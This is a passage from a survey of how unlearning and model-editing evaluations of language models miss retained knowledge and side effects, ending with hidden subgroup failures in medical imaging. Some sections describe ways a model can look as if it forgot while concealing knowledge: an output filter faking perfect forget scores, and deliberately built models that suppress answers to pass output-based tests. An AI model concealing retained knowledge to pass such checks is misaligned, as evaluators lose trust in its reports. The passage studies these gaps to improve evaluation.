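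Their experiment also showed an error in the opposite direction. When they left in the news facts that also occur in the retain set, those facts made up 45% of the questions but about 72% of the exact matches after unlearning. A test that includes them penalises a method for preserving what it should preserve. Higher recall of the removed text makes unlearning look less effective, although Jiang and colleagues describe the effect as making it look more effective.

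### Rewordings

Testing every fact is not enough if the test uses the same wording as the unlearning procedure. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small language models, then made 820 unlearned versions by various methods. They also trained matching reference models on everything except the facts to be removed. Evaluators commonly compare an unlearned model with such a reference on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the models that looked adequate in this comparison and tested them on new wordings.

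The models still gave the removed facts much higher probability than facts they had never learned. Their average loss on the removed facts was 2.82 nats (units of log probability) lower, which makes the right answer about 17 times as probable. Methods that raise the loss on particular sentences were especially prone to this. Depending on the method, 77% to 87% of the models they produced still retained knowledge of the removed facts. Similarly, Rinberg and colleagues found that unlearned models do much better on neighbouring topics than on the original WMDP questions.

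Changing the question format can also reveal knowledge that survived unlearning. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) cite a model that had unlearned Harry Potter through sentence completions but could still answer multiple-choice questions about the books. They also show that a model can get a perfect forget score without forgetting anything. They left the model unchanged and added a filter that replaces the reply with a refusal if the question or answer contains the full name of a TOFU author the model was meant to forget. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about those authors and none of the questions about other authors. The one exchange that got through used only an author's last name.

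Thaker and colleagues found a less deliberate example in ECO, a published method that uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions and then corrupts the model's input. On WMDP, the classifier relied on a line naming the subject, which the testing software puts before each question. This line often contained the word "college" in MMLU questions but never in WMDP questions. Without the line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time. ECO's low score on WMDP therefore depended on a feature that real requests would not have.

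### Questions that mix removed and retained knowledge

Some real questions involve both knowledge that a model should forget and knowledge that it should keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon.

Thaker and colleagues asked about two TOFU authors in one prompt, one forgotten and one retained. A retrained model invents an answer about the first author and answers correctly about the second. In their example, ECO treated the whole prompt as harmless, and the model named both authors correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. Thaker and colleagues do not report how often the forgotten half leaked. They measured only the retained half, on which both methods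 did much worse than when given that question alone, usually because the model refused to answer.

Hu and colleagues extended this test to four sets of material in the BLUR benchmark. They measured how much of the original model's answer to a retained question reappeared after unlearning. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the overlap was 0.31 when they asked the retained question alone and 0.14 when they added a forgotten one. On hazardous biology and chemistry, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Some of this drop may come from the longer prompt, but Hu and colleagues do not give the same comparison for the original models, so it is unclear how much.

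Their results also suggest that the forgetting may not have been selective. The gradient-ascent model's answers overlapped with the original's by 0.29 on Harry Potter questions, almost as much as on unrelated fiction (0.31). The low forget score may just reflect a change in how the model words all its answers. Hu and colleagues found that deliberate attempts can bring back some removed knowledge, so ordinary questions set only a lower limit on what a model has kept.

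### People with unusual records

In privacy cases, the surviving information may belong to particular people. Evaluators usually choose the records to delete at random, so rare kinds of record seldom appear in the test. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, using Enron emails in which the Houston area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times and the Allentown code, 484, occurs once. "Minority" in their title means any rare value in the data, not necessarily a demographic group.

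Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets, each 1% of the training data. The first was a random sample of emails. The second contained the same emails with every area code changed to 484, so any difference in results between these two sets must come from the area codes. The third contained real emails with the rarest area codes.

Like the MUSE researchers, they measured leakage with membership inference attacks. An attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random deleted record above a random unseen one, so 0.5 means guessing. The leakage score is

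(AUC on the unlearned model − AUC on the retrained model) / AUC on the retrained model

The signs are the reverse of those in the MUSE results, so a positive score here means that traces of the deleted records remain. The table gives results for the simplest attack, which uses only the model's loss on each email.

| Method | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, altered | GPT-2, rare | Llama-2, random | Llama-2, altered | Llama-2, rare |
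|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Retraining the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.057 | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.170 |

On GPT-2, retraining the last layers looks almost perfect in the random test, but leakage is more than four times as high for the rare codes. Wei and colleagues conclude that standard tests underestimate the risk to minorities by at least 20% in most cases. The results are less uniform on Llama-2, where gradient ascent moved furthest from the reference on the random emails, so the standard test overstated the problem for rare ones.

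Much of the gap existed before unlearning, when GPT-2 leaked 79% more about the emails with rare codes than about random emails because it had memorised those with rare codes more strongly. Gradient ascent reduced leakage by 63% for the emails with rare codes and 53% for the random ones, but retraining the last layers widened the relative gap, with reductions of 64% and 86%. The remaining leakage is what matters to the people concerned. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result of the three tests.

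### Why an average attack score can miss a few people

Even a test on rare records can hide the worst cases, because AUC is itself an average. Suppose a developer deletes 1,000 records and an attacker can identify 10 of them with certainty but has to guess about the other 990. The AUC is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

The attacker can name, without error, ten people whose records were in the training data. The leakage score is still only 0.01, which suggests nearly perfect deletion, if the retrained model's AUC is 0.5. A more revealing measure is the share of deleted records that an attack identifies at a very low false positive rate. If the attack may wrongly flag only one in a thousand unseen records, guessing would identify 0.1% of the deleted records, while this attack would identify at least 1%.

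In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) built an audit that avoids some of this dilution. In each run, they train a model on half of a set of candidate batches and then unlearn those batches. The auditor guesses from the final model whether each candidate batch was used in training. It may abstain when it is uncertain, because low-confidence guesses dilute the evidence. If it is certain about 10 batches out of 100 and has to guess on the rest, it will get about 55 right, and random guessing would do at least that well 18% of the time. If it answers only for the 10, it will get them all right, which random guessing would do about one time in a thousand.

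The audit converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε. ε limits how far the unlearned model can differ from the reference, because no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested image classifiers and models of Shakespeare's text. Two methods with mathematical guarantees had very small bounds. Methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retain set, often had bounds above 50, so large that some outcomes revealed the deletion almost with certainty.

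A high bound refutes a claim of deletion, but a low bound does not prove deletion, because a better attack might find more. The attacker in the audit also has unusual advantages, since it knows the model's initial weights and the order of the training data and can repeat the whole procedure many times.

### Knowledge in the internal representations

A model can stop giving an answer while its internal representations still contain the information needed to give it. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. They froze each network, discarded its final layer, and trained a new one, called a linear probe, on images from all classes, including the forgotten ones. If the probe recognises the forgotten classes, the network's features still distinguish them.

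The table shows the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and NegGrad+ is a weighted form of gradient difference. The unlearned networks' accuracy on these classes was between 0% and 5.5% with their own final layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
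| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |

The probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it to the retrained reference. That network never saw the forgotten classes, but the probe could still recognise them from features the network had learned from other images. On CIFAR-100, every unlearned network in the table scored below the reference, so these results are no evidence that knowledge of the classes survived. The evidence is much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the probe scored at least 24 points above the reference for all four methods. On CIFAR-10, the strength of the evidence depends on the method.

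Gao and colleagues trace the effect to the final layer, which holds one weight vector for each class. In a well-trained network, each vector points in the same direction as the average features of its class. Their analysis shows that gradient ascent can succeed by turning the forgotten class's vector to point the opposite way. The network then never chooses that class, although the features of its images still form a distinct cluster. To check this, they applied seven unlearning methods to the final layer alone. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to zero or almost zero with every method.

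Their remedy fixes each weight vector to the average features of its class, so that the final layer cannot mask what the features contain. It cut the probe's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class from 85.3% to 31.2% when combined with UNSIR, a method that damages the forgotten class with specially designed noise and then repairs the others. It worked badly with random labels, and the network still recognised 80.7% of the forgotten images. Gao and colleagues count a probe score below the reference's as an improvement, but unlearning is usually defined as matching the reference.

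### Certifying removal without a retrained reference

Most of these comparisons depend on a retrained reference, which developers of large models rarely have. Yang and Yeung tested what an evaluator can establish without one. The same question arises when developers use model editing to delete a fact.

Their most successful test uses comparison facts of the same kind that the model never learned. For each fact, the evaluator calculates

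Δ = loss under the unlearned model − loss under the base model

where the base model is the version from before any of the invented facts were taught. Real forgetting should give removed facts and comparison facts similar values of Δ. If the values for the removed facts are clearly lower, the model still knows something about them. All the questions use new wordings.

The test needs enough comparison facts to work. With four removed facts and four comparison facts, there are only 70 ways to divide the eight ranks between the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models at a time, so they had to lower the usual 5% threshold to 0.25%. None of the 820 models could fail, however much it remembered. With 16 comparison facts there are 4,845 possible divisions, and 498 models failed. Adding comparison facts takes little work, because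 the evaluator only has to run the models on them.

On questions held back for a final check, the model that still retained the facts failed the test in all 45 combinations of model and random seed, and the retrained reference passed in 44. But passing is weak evidence that the facts were removed. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% were as close to the level of a model that never learned the facts as two retrained models typically are to each other.

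Yang and Yeung also tried a stricter certificate, which added fixed limits on the damage to retained knowledge. Only 3 of the 820 models met every condition, and the retrained reference did so in 1 of the 45 cases. Even the original model, which had lost nothing, usually failed the limit for retained facts, so the limits were too strict to judge any model by. When they reset the limits using the reference's own scores and the variation between repeated retraining runs, the procedure certified a model in 15 cases and abstained in the other 30. But this version requires the retraining that the certificate was meant to avoid.

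Yang and Yeung also built models that kept all the knowledge that was supposed to be removed but gave the relevant answers an artificially low score at the output. In 12 of the 45 cases, such a model passed every test based on outputs. They argue that no finite set of questions can rule out this kind of concealment, so they offer their tests only for models whose developers have not tried to deceive the evaluator.

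## Side effects that model editing scores miss

When someone edits one fact in a model, they know which answer should change, but it is harder to choose which other answers to check. Evaluators usually test a few rewordings of the new fact and a few facts about other subjects. An editing method can therefore score close to 100% while damaging the model's other knowledge about the subject of the edit.

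### Four scores and a worked example

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define four measures. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original question. Generalization is the same share for rewordings of that question. The formula for locality, also called specificity, is

locality = (number of prompts x for which f′(x) = f(x)) / N

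Here f is the original model, f′ is the edited one, and N is the number of unrelated prompts in the sample. The score measures agreement with the original model, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a success. Portability is accuracy on questions that require applying the edit elsewhere, such as those whose answers follow from the new fact.

Suppose a model stores the fact that Anna Keller, a fictional engineer born in Leipzig, works for Toyota. An editor changes her employer in the model to Volkswagen, then asks the model five questions.

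| Question | Right answer after the edit | Edited model's answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs Anna Keller? | Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Reliability |
| Which company does Anna Keller work for? | Volkswagen | Volkswagen | Generalization |
| Who employs Paul Weber? | Toyota | Toyota | Locality |
| Where was Anna Keller born? | Leipzig | Wolfsburg | Usually none |
| In which country is Anna Keller's employer based? | Germany | Japan | Portability |

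This model gets perfect scores for reliability, generalization and locality, although two of its five answers are wrong. A question about Keller's birthplace counts as an unrelated prompt, because the edit should not change the answer, but evaluators usually test locality with prompts about other subjects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced both ROME and CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert. CounterFact's locality prompts are about other subjects with the same original answer, which here means other Toyota employees. For ZsRE, the other common dataset, evaluators use general-knowledge questions from a separate collection.

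CounterFact's locality score is also lenient, since it compares the probabilities of only two answers. If the edited model now names Honda as Weber's employer, it still passes as long as it gives Toyota a higher probability than Volkswagen. The ROME paper then takes the harmonic mean of this score and the scores for the edit and its paraphrases.

### Other facts about the edited subject

Yao and colleagues added the missing questions when they tested edits, one at a time, on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The table compares the results with ordinary locality. MEND trains a second network to turn a training gradient into a small change to the model's weights. SERAC stores the edits in a memory without changing the weights, and uses a classifier to decide when they apply.

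| Method | Locality, ZsRE | Locality, CounterFact | Other facts about the subject | Facts that follow from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.2% | 93.6% | 78.9% | 50.9% |
| MEMIT | 99.6% | 97.2% | 86.8% | 52.7% |
| MEND | 97.4% | 93.8% | 73.5% | 11.3% |
| SERAC | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 5.5% |

ROME's failure rate is about 6% on CounterFact's locality prompts but 21% on other facts about the edited subject. Yao and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on these other facts, which seems generous for ROME and the other two methods that change weights. SERAC, by contrast, leaves almost everything unchanged, including answers that should have changed.

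Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested related facts more systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. After the edit, the model should also list Prince as Carminowe's sibling (logical generalization). Its answers about the professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's (compositionality I), and its answers about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe (compositionality II). The edit should also apply when a question calls Prince "Prince Roger Nelson" (subject aliasing). The model should still list Prince's sister Tyka as his sibling (preservation) and name the same mother as before (relation specificity).

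The edits cover 2,000 facts recently added to the database Wikidata, along with 1,000 random facts and 1,000 about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The gap between a relation-specificity score and 100% therefore directly measures collateral loss.

That loss was large. On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), relation specificity averaged 34.4% after MEND, 37.6% after ROME and 39.1% after MEMIT. On GPT-J, it was about 39% for ROME and 40% for MEMIT on the random facts, roughly half of what Yao and colleagues found for the same model and methods. The two studies used different questions and scored answers differently. Cohen and colleagues let the model write up to 20 tokens freely, whereas the usual editing test gives it parts of the correct answer.

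A comparison with in-context editing suggests that the weight changes cause much of this loss. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and leaves the weights unchanged. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, relation specificity for popular subjects was 78.0% with in-context editing and 20.6% with ROME. The comparison is imperfect because each method was scored only on its own successful edits.

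The overall RippleEdits score hides large differences between the six scores it averages. For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and popular subjects, the average was 49.6%. Subject aliasing and preservation both scored 100%, while relation specificity scored 24.3% and logical generalization 6.7%. Scores also varied with the kind of subject. ROME's logical generalization on GPT-J was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular subjects, perhaps because popular subjects have more connected facts to update.

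### Prompts that mention the edit

Locality prompts are normally given to the model on their own. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put the edited fact in front of each one and called the result CounterFact+. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then give the edited model this new fact followed by a prompt about Montesquieu's native language, which the model should still complete with "French".

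| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also scores lower on the longer prompts, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent words. A fair comparison therefore uses the unedited model's score on the same prompts. ROME scores 4 points below that baseline on CounterFact and 30 points below it on CounterFact+. MEMIT's gap grows from 1 point to 23, while fine-tuning's grows from 4 to 9. Fine-tuning has the best specificity on CounterFact+, though Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues note that it generalizes less well to paraphrases of the edit.

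They also measured changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P′(w))

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, where P is the original model and P′ is the edited one. This divergence detects changes that comparing two answers would miss, such as Weber's move to Honda. Adding the edited fact to the prompt made it about 5 times larger for ROME, 11 times larger for MEMIT and 1.6 times larger for fine-tuning. These side effects matter most in conversations that mention the edited subject, which is when users are most likely to need the edit.

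### Collapse after one edit

Occasionally, a single edit ruins the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied single CounterFact edits to fresh copies of three models and measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. The original GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 68, and they counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses on GPT-2 XL, 85 on GPT-J and 21 on Llama-2-7B.

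If the researchers used all of CounterFact, fewer than 4 in 1,000 edits caused a collapse, even in GPT-J. In GPT-J's worst case, accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, close to guessing. If all 85 collapsed models had lost that much, the average PIQA accuracy of all the edited models would have fallen by only 0.09 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have missed these failures because they relied on averages or tested only a sample of edits.

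Locality is measured on a small sample of unrelated prompts, which is evidently a poor test of the model as a whole. It can miss a collapse even when edits are scored individually. Changing the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 6,275 and cut its PIQA accuracy from 70.8% to 54.6%, but locality for that edit was perfect. An edit that changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto had zero locality but almost no effect on perplexity or PIQA accuracy.

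In most of the edits that ruined GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single common word, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada", at the start of the prompt. Akshat Gupta and colleagues later published R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME designed to prevent collapse. The original collapse rates therefore don't apply to every current implementation, but they show how an average can hide rare failures.

### General tasks after many edits

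Smaller side effects can also accumulate. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editing methods on three models and eight tasks, including reasoning, summarization and sentiment analysis. Performance tended to fall as the number of edits grew. With one method, Knowledge Neurons, a single edit brought performance close to zero on every task.

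Gu and colleagues then developed RECT, which keeps only the weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights. Keeping the top 40% preserved more than 94% of the editing performance and protected abilities such as summarization and question answering, but they report that some tasks, including sentiment analysis, remained a problem.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most editing methods preserved Llama-2-7B's general abilities for up to about 20 successive edits. With more edits, ROME caused a sharp decline, while PMET, a method based on MEMIT, did little damage even after hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models returned empty strings or random characters.

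The safe number of edits also depends on which facts are edited. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Llama-2-7B's PIQA accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.0% after 107 ordinary ROME edits in a row. After 107 edits that had each caused a collapse in at least one model, it fell to 54.0%.

### Edits that change answers about some groups more than others

In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) edited facts about people and tested whether the damage varied with the property edited and with the person's race, gender or origin. In one experiment, they edited one property of a person and then asked GPT-J about another property of the same person. The table shows how often GPT-J gave the correct answer the highest probability.

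| Property edited | Property tested | Before | After MEND | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Field of work | 24% | 2% | 7% |
| Birthplace | Field of work | 22% | 15% | 12% |
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18% | 8% | 13% |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28% | 11% | 20% |
| Birthplace, citizenship or field of work | Gender | 100% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| Average in the paper | | 49% | 42% | 44% |

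Editing a person's gender with MEND left the model almost unable to name that person's field of work. The paper's average fell by only 7 points, partly because it includes three tests of gender on which the model stayed near 100%. It also seems to include a pair on which the model was almost never right before the edit, so that score could barely fall. In the four pairs that test work or citizenship, mean accuracy fell from 23% to 9% after MEND and to 13% after MEMIT.

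Halevy and colleagues also tested how editing one person affects answers about others. They looked at people for whom the newly inserted answer was already correct, and compared the model's confidence in that answer with its confidence in the edited person's original answer. After MEMIT edits, the most affected model, Mistral-instruct, became less confident in the correct answer for about 10 of 30 combinations of racial group and property. The same happened for 9 of 35 combinations for geographic origin and 3 of 8 for gender. Across the five models, the most affected racial groups were Black, East Asian and Jewish people.

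The worst-affected groups varied by method and model. Fine-tuning GPT-J particularly harmed answers about people from North America and Europe. In both Mistral models and Llama 2, MEMIT reduced confidence in answers about men more than in answers about women. The results are good evidence that edits affect groups unequally, but not that one group always fares worst. They also measure confidence, which can fall without changing the answer.

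Three annotators compared 252 pairs of free-text descriptions that GPT-J wrote before and after MEMIT edits, and found significantly more sexism after gender edits and more xenophobia after citizenship edits. After one gender edit, the model described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as a female cat, an error that a test with one-word answers would have missed.

### How the tests inflated success rates

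Evaluators also overestimated how often the edits worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the problem to teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time. Suppose an edit should teach a model that Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in physics. If the model begins with "Albert", the tester records one error, supplies "Wilhelm" and asks for the next word. The model may then produce "Conrad" and "Röntgen" and score two out of three, although a user would have got the wrong name.

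The usual tests have three other weaknesses. They repeat the exact prompt used for the edit, cut the reply to the length of the correct answer, and give credit for partly correct answers. The researchers corrected these weaknesses in controlled tests on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a benchmark they built from ordinary question-answering datasets. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory.

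| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 80.5% |
| No correct tokens supplied | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 54.5% |
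| Reply not cut to the right length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 34.4% |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the mean from 80.5% to 61.3%, and letting replies run to their natural end lowered it by another 20 points. When the prompt contained no instructions, teacher forcing changed the score by only 4 points, while cutting replies short changed it by 61. In a separate test of six methods on Llama-2-7B-chat, the average success rate was 38.5% under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations.

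In some of the failures in the last row, the edited model may give the right name but then continue, repeating it or adding something irrelevant. In others it contradicts itself, as when it answered that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Users would object to all of these replies, but only some of them show that the edit failed.

Results were much worse after 1,000 successive edits. Success under realistic conditions averaged about 9% across the methods and three models. Locality averaged 21%, but this average combines GRACE's 100% on every model with an average of about 4% for the other methods. GRACE scored 100% because it left unrelated answers alone, but it also inserted almost none of the new facts.

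### Editing used for unlearning

*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) used editing to remove knowledge instead of correcting it. The researchers made Llama-2-7B forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors by replacing each answer with the word "dummy", a wrong answer or an evasive reply. The next table compares three combinations of editing method and replacement with the retrained reference. One method, IKE, puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The first four rows show the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, out of 100.

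| Questions about | Retrained reference | ROME, "dummy" | IKE, wrong answer | WISE, "dummy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors | 40.8 | 4.1 | 42.4 | 96.5 |
| Other invented authors | 97.6 | 8.9 | 29.0 | 98.2 |
| Real authors | 92.3 | 12.6 | 48.0 | 93.3 |
| World facts | 89.7 | 62.6 | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| Combined utility, out of 1 | 0.614 | 0.153 | 0.473 | 0.610 |

ROME kept about 70% of the reference's overlap on world facts but only 9% on the other invented authors, the material closest to what it removed. The distance curves for unlearning show the same kind of pattern. The utility score is a harmonic mean of nine measures, so it can reveal a serious problem but not where the problem is.

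ROME still passed TOFU's statistical test of forgetting, which compares the relative probabilities of right and wrong answers in the unlearned and retrained models. Its p-value was 0.121, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But its overlap on the forgotten authors was a tenth of the reference's, so its answers were very different from those of a model that had never learned about them. IKE also passed and came much closer to the reference, but it leaves the original knowledge in the weights. WISE kept its high utility largely because it failed to forget. The version that Hossain and Kagal tested did not apply its edits when generating text.

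### Side-effect tests in layers

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of testing at several distances from an edit. To stop a model from reproducing a memorised passage, the method finds neurons that promote a particular word in the passage and changes the vectors those neurons write into the network. On OLMo-7B, at most five such changes per passage left 24.5% of 634 passages recoverable, compared with 32.0% for an earlier method, REVS.

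The checks for side effects have three levels. The narrowest uses other texts in which the suppressed word is correct. If an edit makes "single" less likely after the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, the model should still predict "single" where it belongs in other sentences. The middle level measures changes in next-word probabilities on random text. The broadest measures perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on three standard tasks.

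In the narrowest layer, the new method damaged 19.3% of the original model's correct predictions, compared with 4.1% for REVS. Every broad task score changed by less than 0.4 points. With a limit of 20 changes per passage, only 2.1% of passages remained recoverable, but damage in the narrowest layer rose to 53.3%. A developer who looked only at the broad tasks would have seen almost no damage. The new method suppressed passages better than REVS on OLMo-7B, but REVS did better on the other three models.

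Hakimi and colleagues then made successive edits without restoring the model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over three orderings of the same edits.

| Method and number of passages edited | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | Wikidata questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, 50 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −1.3 |
| New method, 100 | −14.8 | −7.0 | −15.3 |
| REVS, 50 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
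| REVS, 100 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, and ARC-Challenge consists of science questions. After 100 passages, the new method had lowered scores on HellaSwag and Wikidata by about twice as many points as on ARC-Challenge. The order of the edits mattered even more. Across the three orders, perplexity rose by between 1.5 and 107.7, so the average rise describes none of them well.

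### Newer methods and general benchmarks

There is evidence that some newer editing methods preserve performance on general benchmarks after moderate numbers of edits. PMET held up for hundreds of edits, and REVS lost at most about a point on each task after 100. The early results for ROME and Knowledge Neurons are therefore a poor guide to the best current methods.

But general benchmarks are averages too, and by the dilution formula, a stable MMLU score can hide large losses in small subjects. These benchmarks also contain few questions about the people and things that edits concern. Suppose a developer edits facts about 100 little-known people, and the model can no longer recall six of the ten other facts it could recall about each. The model has lost 600 facts, but its MMLU score might not change at all. A stable score helps rule out collapse, but it gives almost no information about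 the losses that Cohen and colleagues found.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* offers a stronger defence of broad scores, reporting that editing reduces different abilities roughly equally. If that were generally true, a few broad scores might be enough. However, the paper compares whole benchmarks, such as MMLU for world knowledge and GSM8K for arithmetic, and does not address losses within each one. The uneven task losses after 100 edits to OLMo-7B are also evidence against equal loss as a general rule.

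*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports all six RippleEdits criteria separately for 100 edits to popular subjects. It studies diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. On each criterion, these models scored within or above the range of two conventional models. However, the scores count only successful edits, and the number of those varied from 18 to 99. A method that succeeds only on the easiest edits could therefore appear to cause less damage than one that also succeeds on hard ones, and the paper warns against comparing the scores without allowing for this.

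## Hidden subgroup failures in clinical AI and how they were found

Medical imaging researchers found narrow failures behind good average scores in models that had not undergone editing or unlearning. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the term "hidden stratification" for the problem of a model doing badly on a group of cases that the labels do not distinguish. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a model can consistently miss one kind without the test results showing it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) published a longer version under the same title.

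Unlike an unlearned model, a newly trained diagnostic model has no earlier version to compare it with, so clinical researchers compare its scores on different groups of patients. The hard part is working out which groups to compare, and evaluators of language models face the same difficulty.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and makes it collapse. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an x-ray. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a patient who already has a drain is in much less danger.

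Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest x-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the test images for drains so the team could score the network separately on cases with and without them.

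The network's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random x-ray with a pneumothorax above a random one without) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged half of the unaffected x-rays, the network missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without one.

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the network recognised cases that doctors had already treated. This proportion reflected the patients the hospital had x-rayed, but a hospital would want such a network mainly for the untreated 20%. A regulator who saw only the overall result could have approved the network for a task it did poorly.

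The published figures do not fit together exactly. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same unaffected x-rays, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two group scores:

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91

The reported value is 0.87. Perhaps each group had its own comparison images, or the 80% comes from a different count. In either case, the gap of 0.17 between the groups would remain.

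### Fractures, joint disease and the four causes

The same study covers two other sets of x-rays. One contains hip x-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The other, MURA, contains x-rays of shoulders, arms and hands that radiologists had labelled "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary work. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model detects.

| Task | Measure | Overall | Best group | Worst group |
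|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | AUC | 0.87 | 0.94 (chest drain) | 0.77 (no drain) |
| Abnormal limb | AUC | 0.91 | 0.98 (metal implants) | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 98.1% | 100% (moderately displaced or in several pieces) | 90.0% (subtle) |

The hip-fracture detector had an overall AUC of 0.994. It was weakest on subtle fractures and on cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. It detected 91.1% of the cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the 643 fractures but, by these figures, more than half of those it missed. The AUCs for subtle and cervical fractures did not differ significantly from the overall AUC. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, and the weakness was clear only at the threshold chosen for use.

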